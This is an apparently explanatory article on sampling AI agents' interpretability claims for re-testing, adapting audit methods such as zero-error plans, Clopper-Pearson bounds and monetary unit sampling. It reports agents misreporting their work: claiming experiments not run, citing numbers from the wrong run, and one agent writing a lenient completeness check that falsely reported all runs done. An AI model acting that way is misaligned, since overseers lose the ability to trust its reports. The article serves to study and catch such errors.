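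The agent seemed to compete with the human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the result. One is that the agent may have remembered published findings. When they asked Claude about the best-known circuit, which completes sentences like the earlier example about Mary and John, it listed the attention heads and their roles without running anything. It had not mentioned this knowledge while analysing the circuit, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, also had prior knowledge of the circuit.

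An agent can also match a published analysis by guessing. The published analyses divide each circuit into only two to seven groups of components, so even a vague explanation has a fair chance of matching the right description. For the circuit with two groups, a random choice would be right half the time. Claude could guess a plausible mechanism even for a circuit it showed no sign of remembering.

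Doing research also made little difference to the score in this comparison. A simpler system that received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go scored about as well as the agent, which had designed its own experiments and revised its ideas.

Haklay and colleagues tested how much Claude relied on memory by mixing shuffled values into the experimental results for the Mary-and-John circuit. This should have made little difference if Claude had only been reciting the published answer. Accuracy fell sharply once shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mix, so Claude was using the evidence. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, either because Claude may have been falling back on memory or because it may still have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

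Scoring agents against published explanations can also make them look worse than they are. One paper described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Under their scoring, an agent would lose marks for rejecting the label, even though that may be the better reading.

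Agents' accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than their rate of agreement with published work. Khan and colleagues reduced the risk that models were recalling published answers in both of their tests. The answers for the small networks come from the underlying programs, and the paper on the Llama circuit appeared after the training cutoffs reported by the three models' developers.

Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. They used this to score an agent's groupings of heads in a circuit, with higher scores being better. Across five circuits, random groupings averaged between -0.28 and -0.18, while the agent's scored between -0.13 and 0.07 and the experts' between 0.02 and 0.21. The test can show that two heads don't belong together, but it would miss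 a wrong description of what they both do, so it doesn't yield an error rate for claims.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent can also run a sound experiment and then report it wrongly. The best evidence comes from outside interpretability. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write a follow-up to each of 15 papers on subjects such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, had set the research directions and the standards for a good follow-up.

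Only 21 of the 135 resulting papers passed an integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. No papers by the other six agents passed. The most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work that the agent had not done (68).

A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, which helps explain the 84% failure rate. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) counted 469 failures across 2,376 individual criteria, or 20%. With about 18 criteria per paper, even a modest failure rate on each is enough to fail most papers. The results also depended on the judge. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the most passes. On 30 of the papers, it passed six, while a second judge based on Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12.

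Alfaqeeh and colleagues then checked 256 individual numbers from 18 of the papers. For each one, they looked in the agent's files for the result that the sentence described. Forty-five were settings or other things that weren't results. Of the remaining 211, 158 had proper support and 53 did not.

Forty-seven of those 53 numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper gave the baseline method's score as the new method's score. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or the result of a single run as an average over several. One "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a time of 1.57 seconds. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no source for the other six but don't call them invented, since an agent may have computed a value without saving it.

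The raw share of unsupported numbers, 53 in 211 or 25%, can't be used as the error rate because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately oversampled numbers certified by a program they were testing. The program certifies a number when the words around it match the words around the same value in the agent's files. Their weighted figures correct for the oversampling. In the eight papers kept for a final test, the program certified 23% of the numbers. About 95% of the certified numbers had proper support, compared with 57% of the others, which implies that about 34% of all numbers in those papers were unsupported. This is probably too high for the best agents, because the one paper by GPT-6 Astra dropped out of the set before anyone labelled it.

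The same mistake could occur in a mechanism report. Suppose accuracy falls to 0.80 when the agent switches off head H and to 0.34 when it switches off head K. If the report gives 0.34 as the result for H, a reader who searches the agent's files for that number will find it and may be reassured. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, a search of this kind accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Switching off H again would expose the error, as long as the verdict rule specifies how large the effect must be.

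Agents don't reliably catch these problems themselves. Lee and colleagues describe how Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a program to check that the work was complete. The program compared the finished runs with the faulty schedule instead of the original plan and reported that all 41 were done. Lee and colleagues found similarly lenient checking in 58 of the 64 runs they read in detail.

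### Are newer models more reliable?

Khan and colleagues used models from early 2026 or before, and Haklay and colleagues used models from 2025. The closest evidence on models released since then comes from *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten agents based on models including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent had to search 131,072 features of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT for the one that best represents a given concept, such as text in Portuguese.

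The agents were good at finding features that are active on the right texts and inactive on similar ones, such as English texts about Portuguese. The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100, close to the 98.9 for features that experts had chosen. The agents did much worse when Tan and colleagues amplified the features and measured whether the model wrote more about the concept. The best agent scored 31.5 on that test, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features.

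The set-up may explain part of that gap. The agents could measure when features were active but had no tool for steering with them, while some of the experts' features came from a public collection chosen for steering. Tan and colleagues also found that agents often misread their own measurements. None of these scores is an error rate, since the agents were looking for the best feature and there was no list of claims to mark true or false. But the scores suggest that newer agents are still better at identifying when a feature is active than what it causes, and mechanism reports depend on knowing what features cause.

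A newer model can make a larger share of false claims than its predecessor. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examines the claims coding agents make while reasoning about software problems, and estimates that at least 9.6% are false. The rate rose from 9.8% for Qwen3.6 to 12.0% for Qwen3.8, which made nearly twice as many claims. The newer model may have attempted harder questions, such as how the code behaves on complicated inputs. Similarly, an agent that writes longer and more ambitious mechanism reports could make a larger share of false claims even as its ability improves.

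However, the strongest agents in *Into the Unknown* were far more careful than the rest. GPT-6 Astra met 98% of the integrity criteria, while the weakest agent met 54%, so the choice of agent may matter more to a planning guess than the date of the report.

### A guess to plan with

Only some of these results give a share of wrong answers that could stand in for the error rate of a mechanism report.

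| Source | Unit | Models | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Role tags for 163 components | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21% to 33% |
| Khan and colleagues | Descriptions of the same components | The same four | At least 41% |
| Khan and colleagues | Descriptions of ten components in Llama-3-8B | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% to 90% |
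| Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Numbers in eight papers outside interpretability | Eight agents, without GPT-6 Astra | About 34% |
| *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* | Claims in reasoning about software | Several, including Qwen3.8 | At least 9.6% |

A reasonable planning guess is that 20% of an agent's claims about mechanisms are wrong, though anything from 10% to 40% is defensible. The 20% figure is near the bottom of the results for interpretability, which makes some allowance for strict marking and for improvements in models since then. A checker should guess higher if a weaker agent wrote the report or if the agent ran few interventions. The table excludes the share of published claims whose wording goes beyond their evidence, about half in Joshi and colleagues' main ratings, because an overreaching claim can still be true.

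The guess doesn't have to be right, because it only determines how much time the checker sets aside. The upper bound depends only on the claims drawn and the verdicts on them, so a bad guess won't make a bad report look good, though it may waste some re-tests or leave the bound looser than planned.

If 20% of a report's claims are false, a random sample of 15 has about a 96% chance of including at least one false claim, because the chance that all 15 are true is 0.8^15, or about 3.5%. If each re-test takes an hour, checking the sample takes about two days' work.

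One false claim isn't always a reason to reject a report. If only 5% of a report's claims were false, which many readers could accept, a sample of 15 would still contain an error more than half the time. Three errors would be much stronger evidence, since a report with a 5% error rate would produce three or more less than 4% of the time, while one with a 20% error rate would do so about 60% of the time. A small sample is therefore often enough to reject a poor report, and a reader who accepts only samples with no errors will reject nearly all poor reports.

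Accepting a good report takes more work. Fifteen clean re-tests only show that the error rate is below about 18%. To show that it is below 5%, the checker of the example report would need more than fifty re-tests without a single error. Even a very good report might fail this test, because if six of the 300 claims were false, a sample of that size would contain at least one of them about 70% of the time. A checker who expects the report to be good should therefore plan a sample large enough to accept it despite an error or two.

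## How many claims must be re-tested to bound the error rate?

The checker must first choose the tolerable error rate, the acceptable risk of passing a report whose true rate is higher, and the number of false claims allowed in the sample. With a tolerable rate of 5%, a 5% risk and no false claims allowed in the sample, a very long report requires 59 re-tests. The example report, which has 300 claims, requires 54.

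Both figures assume that every claim matters equally and that every re-test gives the right verdict. They also assume that the checker picks the claims with a random number generator, so that every set of 54 is equally likely. Taking every tenth claim from a random starting point doesn't meet this last assumption. The example report lists its claims in groups of ten, so if the agent opens each group with its safest claim, the sample will contain either all of those opening claims or none of them.

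### When the sample may contain no errors

Suppose a share p of the claims on a very long list is false. A claim drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p, so n claims are all true with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is the tolerable error rate, this is the chance that a report right at the limit passes the check. The checker wants that chance to be no more than 5%, and therefore solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

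For a tolerable error rate of 5%, n is 2.996 divided by 0.0513, or 58.4, which the checker rounds up to 59. Reports with higher error rates pass less often, so their chance of passing is also at most 5%.

When p is small, n is roughly 3/p, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p and ln 0.05 is close to −3. This approximation gives slightly more re-tests than necessary, so the bound still holds.

| Tolerable error rate | Re-tests needed, all clean | Shortcut, 3/p |
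|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 15 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |

The shortcut also gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3/n after n clean re-tests, so 100 give a bound of about 3%.

Lowering the tolerable rate increases the sample size far more than lowering the risk does. Halving the tolerable rate doubles the sample, while cutting the risk from 5% to 1% raises it only from 59 to 90, because the size depends on the logarithm of the risk. A reader who doesn't have time to test the sample they want should therefore first consider raising the tolerable rate. At an hour per re-test and a 5% risk, a tolerable rate of 5% takes about a week and a half of full-time work, and a rate of 1% takes seven and a half weeks.

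### Room for an error or two

Under the plan above, one false claim in 59 fails the report. To allow one error, the checker adds the probability of drawing exactly one false claim, which could turn up in any of the n places:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1).

With p at 5%, this sum first drops below 0.05 when n is 93. Allowing two errors adds a third term, for the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions two false claims could occupy, and raises the required sample to 124.

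The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2013), written for auditors of EU spending, has a table of numbers to use in place of the 3. They are meant for samples drawn by money value, which is how auditors sample by weight, but they work equally well for counting claims. At a 5% risk, they are 3.00 for no errors, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. Dividing each by a tolerable error rate of 5% gives the third column below.

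| Errors allowed | Re-tests, very long list | Shortcut | Re-tests, example report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 60 | 54 |
| 1 | 93 | 95 | 83 |
| 2 | 124 | 126 | 108 |
| 3 | 153 | 155 | 131 |

Each extra error allowed requires about 30 more re-tests on a long list, and somewhat fewer on the list of 300. The checker has to choose a row before drawing the sample, because planning for 59 re-tests and extending to 93 after finding an error gives the report a second chance to pass, which raises the risk above 5%.

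### Why the example report needs only 54

The formulas so far treat the list as endless, so that drawing one claim leaves the rest unchanged. On a list of 300, each true claim that the checker draws leaves a slightly higher share of false ones behind. The product of fractions for the first sample of 14 claims already allowed for this. It comes from the hypergeometric distribution, and its general form, for n true draws from N claims of which D are false, is

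(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with n fractions in all.

Fifteen false claims would give the example report an error rate of exactly 5%. A sample of 53 claims would miss all 15 of them 5.01% of the time, and a sample of 54 would miss them 4.7% of the time. So if 54 re-tested claims all pass, we can rule out 15 or more false claims at the usual 5% risk, but there could still be up to 14.

Ruling out three or more false claims takes 189 re-tests, and ruling out even one takes 285 of the 300. If only one claim is false, the chance that the sample includes it equals the share of claims re-tested, so a 95% chance of including it requires re-testing 95% of them.

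| Claims on the list | To rule out an error rate of 5% or more | To rule out an error rate of 1% or more | To rule out any false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 54 | 189 | 285 |
| 3,000 | 58 | 284 | 2,850 |
| 30,000 | 59 | 297 | 28,500 |

The figures for a 5% rate hardly change as the list gets longer, because the number of false claims grows with it. A report of 30,000 claims with a 5% error rate has 1,500 false ones, and each draw still has a one-in-twenty chance of hitting one. In the last column there is always just one false claim, so each draw is less likely to hit it in a longer list. A reader whose plans would fail if any single claim were false can't get the assurance they need from a sample. They have to re-test all the claims, or at least all the ones they depend on.

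Auditors often ignore the correction for a short list. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2025) has tables that assume more than 5,000 items. It describes the effect of a smaller population as generally small unless the sample is more than 10% of the population. In the example report, the sample is 18% of the list, and the correction saves five re-tests, or most of a working day.

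### From a finished sample to an upper bound

A plan gives a pass or a fail, but the same sample can also show how high the error rate might be. The usual method is the one C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934.

Suppose the checker re-tests 60 claims from a very long report and finds three false. The best single estimate of the error rate is 3/60, or 5%. To find the upper bound, the checker tries higher rates and works out how often each would produce three errors or fewer. A report with 8% false claims would do so about 28% of the time, so 8% is compatible with the sample. The chance falls to 5% when the error rate is 12.4%, so 12.4% is the upper bound.

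| False claims in 60 re-tests | Share false in the sample | Upper bound, very long list | Upper bound, example report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 4.3% (13 claims) |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 7.0% (21 claims) |
| 3 | 5.0% | 12.4% | 11.3% (34 claims) |

The last column gives the largest number of false claims, out of 300, that the sample doesn't rule out. It is calculated by the same reasoning, but with the hypergeometric distribution.

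The spreadsheet formula BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n−x) gives the bound for x errors in n re-tests from a long list, without trial and error by hand. For 3 errors in 60 re-tests, it returns 12.4%. Dividing the Commission's factors by 60 gives 5.0%, 7.9% and 12.9%, which is close enough for a first look.

Statistical software often gives a two-sided 95% interval by default, which splits the 5% risk between the top and the bottom. For no errors in 60 claims, the top of that interval is 6.0%, while the one-sided 95% upper bound is 4.9%. If the tolerable error rate is 5%, someone who uses the two-sided interval will reject a report that passes the one-sided test they meant to apply.

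The bound matters more than the estimate when the reader decides whether to use the report. Suppose the tolerable error rate is 10% and a sample of 60 claims has three errors. The estimated rate is 5%, but a report with 12% false claims could also have produced this sample, so the check doesn't establish whether the report's error rate is above or below the tolerable limit.

### How often a good report fails

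All the plans so far protect the reader against accepting a bad report, but with small samples, the reader will often reject a good one.

If only 2% of a report's claims are false, its error rate is well below a tolerable 5%, but it will still fail a 59-claim check about 70% of the time. It passes only if all 59 claims are true, and the chance of that is 0.98^59, or about 30%. With an error rate of only 1%, the example report would still fail its own 54-claim plan nearly half the time. Such a failure confirms only what the checker already assumed, that the report contains at least one false claim.

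This mistake is rarer if the checker allows more errors and uses a sample large enough to keep the first risk at 5%. The table gives the figures for the example report. Those in the last column apply when the checker finishes the sample and, if the report fails, re-tests every remaining claim.

| Errors allowed | Re-tests | Chance that a report with 3 false claims (1%) passes | Chance that a report with 6 false claims (2%) passes | Average re-tests at 2%, if a failure leads to a full check |
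|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 55% | 30% | 226 |
| 1 | 83 | 81% | 47% | 198 |
| 2 | 108 | 95% | 63% | 180 |
| 3 | 131 | 100% | 77% | 170 |
| 4 | 152 | 100% | 89% | 169 |
| 5 | 172 | 100% | 97% | 176 |

Passing a report with a 2% error rate about nine times in ten requires re-testing 152 claims, half the list. For a very long list, it requires re-testing 311 claims and allowing up to nine errors. That is more than five times as many re-tests as the plan that allows no errors.

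The plan with the smallest sample can require the most re-tests on average. If a failure means a full check, the plan with 54 re-tests averages 226 on a report with six false claims, because it often fails and the other 246 claims must then be re-tested. The plan with 152 averages 169. At a 1% error rate, the plan with 108 re-tests and two errors allowed needs the fewest on average.

The choice of plan depends on what the checker will do if a report fails, which they should decide before drawing the sample. Instead of doing a full check, they might send the report back to the agent. A wrong rejection then leads to a revision that may take little work, so the 54-claim plan looks better. If they discard failed reports, a wrong rejection loses sound work, and they never learn that it was sound.

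Readers who can accept a looser bound can also protect good reports from rejection with far fewer re-tests. The large samples are needed to distinguish error rates of 2% and 5%, which produce similar samples. With a tolerable rate of 10%, the checker can re-test 57 claims of the example report and allow two errors, with less than a 5% risk of accepting a report that has 30 or more false claims. A report with six false claims then passes more than nine times in ten. This plan takes about as much work as the zero-error plan at 5%.

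If the agent's error rate is near the planning guess of 20%, a 54-claim sample is almost certain to fail. According to FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, auditors who test a company's controls first estimate the error rate from what they know of the controls or from a small number of items. If the expected rate is unacceptably high, they normally don't run the test. A checker who expects a high error rate could likewise ask the agent to correct its work first, then run the 54 re-tests on the revised report.

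### From telephone parts to ledgers

The idea of treating the two mistakes separately comes from factories. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked on inspecting telephone equipment, which arrived in batches too large to examine piece by piece. Their method, published in 1929, is the basis of acceptance sampling. An inspector draws a fixed number of parts from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number of them are defective.

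Dodge and Romig called the chance of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In their scheme, inspectors checked every part in a rejected batch and replaced the defective ones. Dodge and Romig looked for the plan that kept the consumer's risk at 10% with the least total inspection, including the inspection of rejected batches. The last column of the table above applies their reasoning to claims.

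Factory inspectors saw batch after batch from the same production line, so they knew the usual defect rate and could choose a sampling plan to suit it. Someone checking a single report can only guess the likely error rate. If a laboratory produced dozens of mechanism reports with one agent and kept the results of its spot checks, it could choose its plans the way Dodge and Romig did.

Accountants took up random sampling in the following decade. According to the National Academies, they knew of its merits by 1933 and seem to have used it at first only for compliance tests, which check whether a company's staff followed a required procedure, such as having a manager approve each invoice. The auditor counts only whether the procedure was followed, regardless of the invoice's size. Auditors call this attribute sampling. Re-testing claims works the same way when each claim is either true or false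 and is counted once.

### What the audit standards fix and what they leave open

The British and Irish auditing standards don't prescribe a sample size, and auditors may set it with a formula or by professional judgement. The British text requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to "an acceptably low level", and *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), from the Irish regulator IAASA, has the same wording. Sampling risk is the risk that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by testing everything. The standard doesn't define how low is acceptable.

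For a sample to count as statistical, the auditor must select the items at random and use probability theory to evaluate the result. A sample chosen by eye doesn't qualify, however large it is.

The PCAOB's AS 2315 requires auditors to consider the tolerable rate of deviations (failures to follow the procedure), the likely rate, and the allowable risk of trusting the controls too much when they set the size of a sample for testing controls. It gives 5% to 10% as an example of that risk, and suggests a tolerable rate of 5% or less when the auditor relies on the sample alone, or 10% or more when the auditor also relies on other tests. An auditor may choose the sample size without statistical formulas, but the sample should ordinarily be at least as large as a well-designed statistical one.

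AS 2315 contains one worked example, with a tolerable rate of 5% and a sample of 60. If the auditor finds no deviations, they may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. If they find two or more, they may conclude that it is too high. The figures above support both conclusions. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 60 contains no errors 4.6% of the time and two or fewer 42% of the time. The example doesn't cover exactly one deviation. At the same true rate, a sample contains one error or none 19% of the time, so a checker who accepts only a 5% risk has to fail a report with one error in its sample.

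Both standards treat wrong acceptance as the more serious mistake. The international standard does so because wrong acceptance can lead to a wrong audit opinion. The PCAOB treats wrong rejection as a matter of efficiency, reasoning that an auditor who wrongly doubts an account will do more work and ordinarily reach the right answer. That reasoning is sound for auditors, who have other tests available and a duty to finish the audit. It applies to a mechanism report only if the checker also keeps working after a claim fails its re-test.

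GAO gives the most definite numbers. For tests of controls, it uses a tolerable rate of 5% and a 10% risk, which require a sample of 45 if no deviations are allowed, 78 if one is allowed and 105 if two are. GAO accepts a risk this high because its auditors usually get further evidence about the controls from interviews, observation and other tests. A checker whose only evidence is the re-tests can't justify a 10% risk on those grounds.

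For checking whether an agency complied with the law, GAO gives sample sizes of 32 items at a 20% risk if the controls seem to work, and 58 at a 5% risk if they don't. The exact calculation gives 59 for the second case, because 58 leaves a risk of 5.1%. The difference doesn't matter in practice, but it can confuse readers who compare tables.

GAO also lets auditors use a failed sample. An auditor who expected strong controls and finds one deviation in a sample of 45 can't support a tolerable rate of 5%, but can still support a rate of 10%. The auditor may then rely less on the controls and do more checking elsewhere. Similarly, a checker can report the upper bound on the error rate along with the failure, since a reader who tolerates a higher rate may still be able to use the report.

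If the one false claim in a sample of 54 came from an obvious slip, such as a mistyped layer number, the checker still may not dismiss it as a fluke and pass the report. The international standard lets auditors treat an error as an anomaly only in "extremely rare circumstances", and only after extra work gives them a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. For the mistyped number, that would mean checking the layer numbers in all the other claims. Even then, the checker would have shown only that no other claim contains this kind of slip, and the original claim would still be false.

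### Sampling the work of AI laboratories

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose applying the zero-error formula to AI research. They worry that AI systems now write most of the code at leading laboratories while the people responsible understand less and less of it. They want independent auditors to pick pieces of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people in charge of each. Those people would have to explain the work without AI help. If they couldn't, the laboratory would have to pause any release that depends on that work until they could.

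Auditors can't examine everything a laboratory produces, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits are needed to find at least one failure. If the people responsible would fail on 25% of the work, 17 audits give a more than 99% chance of finding a failure, because 0.75^17 is less than 0.01. They suggest 17 audits per quarter as a modest budget.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of meeting a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
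|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation is the same as for claims, but with a risk of 1% instead of 5%. The purpose is slightly different, because the audits are meant to trigger closer scrutiny after a single failure, not to certify a low failure rate. Still, if all 17 audits go well, the share of work that would fail is below 25% at a 1% risk, or below about 16% at the usual 5%. This would rule out a general collapse of understanding, but the people who approved the work could still fail to understand one piece in eight.

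The table assumes that auditors choose at random and that failures are independent. Under the proposal, auditors would spend only part of the budget on random picks and would have considerable freedom to choose work that looks important or suspicious. That freedom probably helps them find failures sooner, and Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to need it when failures are rare. But the bound can be calculated only from the random picks. If only five of the 17 audits were random and none of those five found a failure, the upper bound at a 5% risk would be 45%.

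Auditors who choose a piece of work themselves may look into it and decide that no audit is necessary, but they must audit any work selected by a random draw. A checker of a mechanism report needs the same rule, because if they could replace an awkward claim with an easier one, the sample would no longer be random.

The figure of 17 also assumes that the quarter's work includes an unlimited number of pieces. If a team had completed only 40 pieces of work and would fail on ten of them, 13 audits would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

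Bodkin and colleagues propose an audit that tests whether people understand the work, not whether its conclusions are true. A team could pass the audit by clearly explaining how its agent traced a circuit through a model, even if a fifth of the claims in the report it relies on were false.

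## What changes when some claims matter more than others?

The plans so far give every claim equal weight. Suppose five of the example report's ten headline claims are false and all its other claims are true. The error rate is 5 in 300, or 1.7%, and the report passes the 54-claim plan 37% of the time, even though half of its main conclusions are wrong.

The weighted error rate takes account of how much each claim matters. Every claim gets a weight, and the rate is

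weight of the false claims ÷ weight of all the claims.

The example report assigns 40 points to each headline claim and about 2.07 to each of the other 290 claims, for a total of 1,000. Five false headline claims weigh 200 points, so the weighted error rate is 20%. If 15 of the other claims were false instead, the ordinary error rate would rise to 5%, but the weighted rate would fall to 3.1%.

A sample that gives every claim the same chance of selection puts only a loose limit on the weighted rate of false claims. If 54 re-tests find no false claims, the report could still contain 14. A sample of that size includes about two of the ten headline claims on average. The other eight could all be among the 14 false claims, which would then carry 33% of the weight.

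In accounting, larger entries tend to contain errors more often. For the customer debts that the National Academies describe, the median error rate rises from 2.4% to 4.0% when entries are weighted by dollar value. In mechanism reports, headline claims could be more or less reliable than the rest, because an agent may test them most carefully or overstate them most.

### Drawing points instead of claims

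In monetary unit sampling, auditors draw individual dollars at random and check the entry each dollar belongs to, so a $10,000 entry is a hundred times as likely to be checked as a $100 one. *Monetary-unit sampling* (Horgan, 1994) traces the idea to the statistician W. Edwards Deming, who suggested in 1960 that the sampling unit could be a single dollar. A year later, van Heerden published the first known application to accounts, using guilders.

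A checker can do the same with points of weight. For 60 draws from the example report, the steps are:

1. Put the ten headline claims first, and shuffle the other 290 into a random order behind them.
2. Lay the claims end to end by weight. The first headline claim covers points 0 to 40, the second covers 40 to 80, and the light claims begin at 400.
3. Divide the total weight by the number of draws. Here 1,000 divided by 60 gives an interval of 16.67 points.
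4. Pick a random starting point between 0 and 16.67, such as 7.2.
5. Move along in steps of 16.67, to 23.9, 40.5, 57.2 and so on, and re-test every claim in which a point lands.

The points at 7.2 and 23.9 both land in the first headline claim, and the next three land in the second. Each headline claim is between two and three intervals wide, so it gets two or three points wherever the checker starts. The ten headline claims together get 24 of the 60 points. The other 36 points land in 36 different light claims, or about one in eight of the light claims. A claim needs only one experiment however many points it gets, so the 60 points require 46 re-tests.

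The shuffle matters because the points are evenly spaced. Without it, a pattern in the order of the claims could bias the sample, as it could if the checker took every tenth claim from a list arranged in groups of ten. Another solution is cell selection, which draws a separate random point within each of the 60 intervals. According to Horgan, its proponents recommended it in 1979 because it takes little extra work and leaves no doubt about rigour.

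Weighted sampling can never select a claim with a weight of zero. Auditors examine entries recorded at zero separately for this reason. A checker should give every claim some weight, however small.

### What a clean sample bounds

If all 46 claims turn out to be true, all 60 points lie in true claims. The formula for a sample without errors then applies to points as it did to claims, and gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the weighted error rate, or 5% by the 3/n shortcut. This takes eight fewer re-tests than the 54-claim plan and includes every headline claim.

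In exchange, the checker learns less about the light claims. With 36 clean re-tests, the upper bound on the share of false light claims is 8.0%, or 23 of the 290. Accounting for the list's finite size lowers that bound to 21. The 54-claim plan would have ruled out 15 or more false claims in the whole report.

The best way to sample claims depends on how the reader will use the report. A reader who wants to know whether its conclusions hold should sample by weight, so that more important claims are more likely to be checked. If the reader will look up individual details and may rely on any one of them, every claim should have the same chance of being checked.

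### Claims that are partly wrong

The simplest verdict rule counts an overstated claim as a full error. Auditors usually count only the part that is wrong. If a company records a debt of $100 and the customer owes $50, half of each recorded dollar is wrong, and auditors call this fraction the taint:

taint = (recorded amount − correct amount) ÷ recorded amount.

Some claims about mechanisms can be partly wrong, by an amount that can be measured. If a report claims that switching off a head lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points and the re-test finds a fall of 30, the claim is overstated by half. If it claims that a circuit works for 50 states and the circuit works for only 46, the claim is overstated by 8%. But a claim that head H carries the state is entirely wrong if H carries the city instead. An effect of half the stated size may also be useless to the reader. The verdict rule should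 therefore list in advance which claims can be partly wrong and how to calculate the fraction.

Stringer's method for samples without errors also handles partial ones. Let u₀ be the upper bound for a sample with no errors, u₁ the bound for one error, and so on. The checker puts the taints in order, largest first, and calculates

u₀ + (u₁ − u₀) × largest taint + (u₂ − u₁) × second-largest taint + …

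For 60 draws, the auditors' factors of 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30 give 5.0%, 7.9% and 10.5% for u₀, u₁ and u₂. Suppose one light claim is overstated by half and everything else in the sample is true. The Stringer bound is

5.0% + 0.5 × (7.9% − 5.0%) = 6.45%,

or about 6.5%. The exact binomial figures give 6.3%. Counting the claim as completely false would give 7.9%. If a second light claim were overstated by a fifth, it would add 0.2 × (10.5% − 7.9%), bringing the bound to 7.0%.

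The result is much higher than the best estimate of the false weight, which is 0.5/60, or 0.8%. This is because the first term allows for errors that the sample missed and counts each one as a completely false claim.

### How cautious is the Stringer bound?

Stringer's formula began as a rule of thumb. When Horgan reviewed the evidence in 1994, every simulation supported the bound, but no one had proved that it is as reliable as intended. Pap and van Zuijlen later proved that it is safe for large samples at the usual confidence levels, as they describe in *Modified Stringer bounds* (2000). For a sample of 60, the evidence still comes from simulations.

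In those simulations, the bound is usually far too high. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga (2020), in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, created sets of accounts with known errors and drew 1,000 samples from each. In nearly all of their tests without understated entries, the 95% Stringer bound exceeded the true error in 98% to 100% of samples.

The excess was largest when errors were rare and small. When 2% of 10,000 accounts were overstated by 10–30% and samples had 100 accounts, the Stringer bound averaged nearly four times the approximate level of a well-calibrated bound. When 10% of accounts were overstated by 50–70% and samples had 500 accounts, it averaged only 8% above that level. Auditors worry about the excess because it leads them to reject sound accounts. It should matter less for mechanism reports if most errors make a claim completely false, since the Stringer bound is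 then the same as the ordinary one.

Statisticians have proposed many replacements. The National Academies calculate several of them for the same invented samples of 100 dollars. The table gives the upper bound on the share of the money that is in error.

| Method | No errors | One entry overstated by 25% | Two entries, overstated by 40% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringer | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.0% |
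| Multinomial | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Moment | 3.0% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Cox and Snell (Bayesian) | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

The multinomial bound sorts the errors by size and finds the worst set of accounts that could plausibly have produced them. The moment bound fits a curve to the likely estimates. Cox and Snell's method combines the sample with the auditor's prior expectations about errors.

Oddly, the moment bound falls by almost half when the auditor finds an error of 25%. If the auditor finds no errors, the method treats any hidden ones as total, but after a 25% error it treats them as similar to that one. That may be reasonable for invoices, where auditors have decades of data on the usual errors, but it is risky for a mechanism report, because one slightly overstated claim is little evidence that the other false claims are only slightly overstated.

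But the moment bound has a good record in accounting. The *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* summarises a 1986 simulation in which it was considerably tighter than the Stringer bound and still tended to exceed its stated 95% confidence. The firm Arthur Andersen adopted it as a replacement, according to Horgan.

Berger and colleagues propose a method that uses the distribution of errors in the sample. Its coverage, the share of samples in which the bound exceeds the true error, was generally closer to 95% than the Stringer bound's. But the method can't give a bound when a sample has no errors, and its coverage was only 86% to 88% in some tests with rare errors and samples of 100. People checking a good report will often face these conditions.

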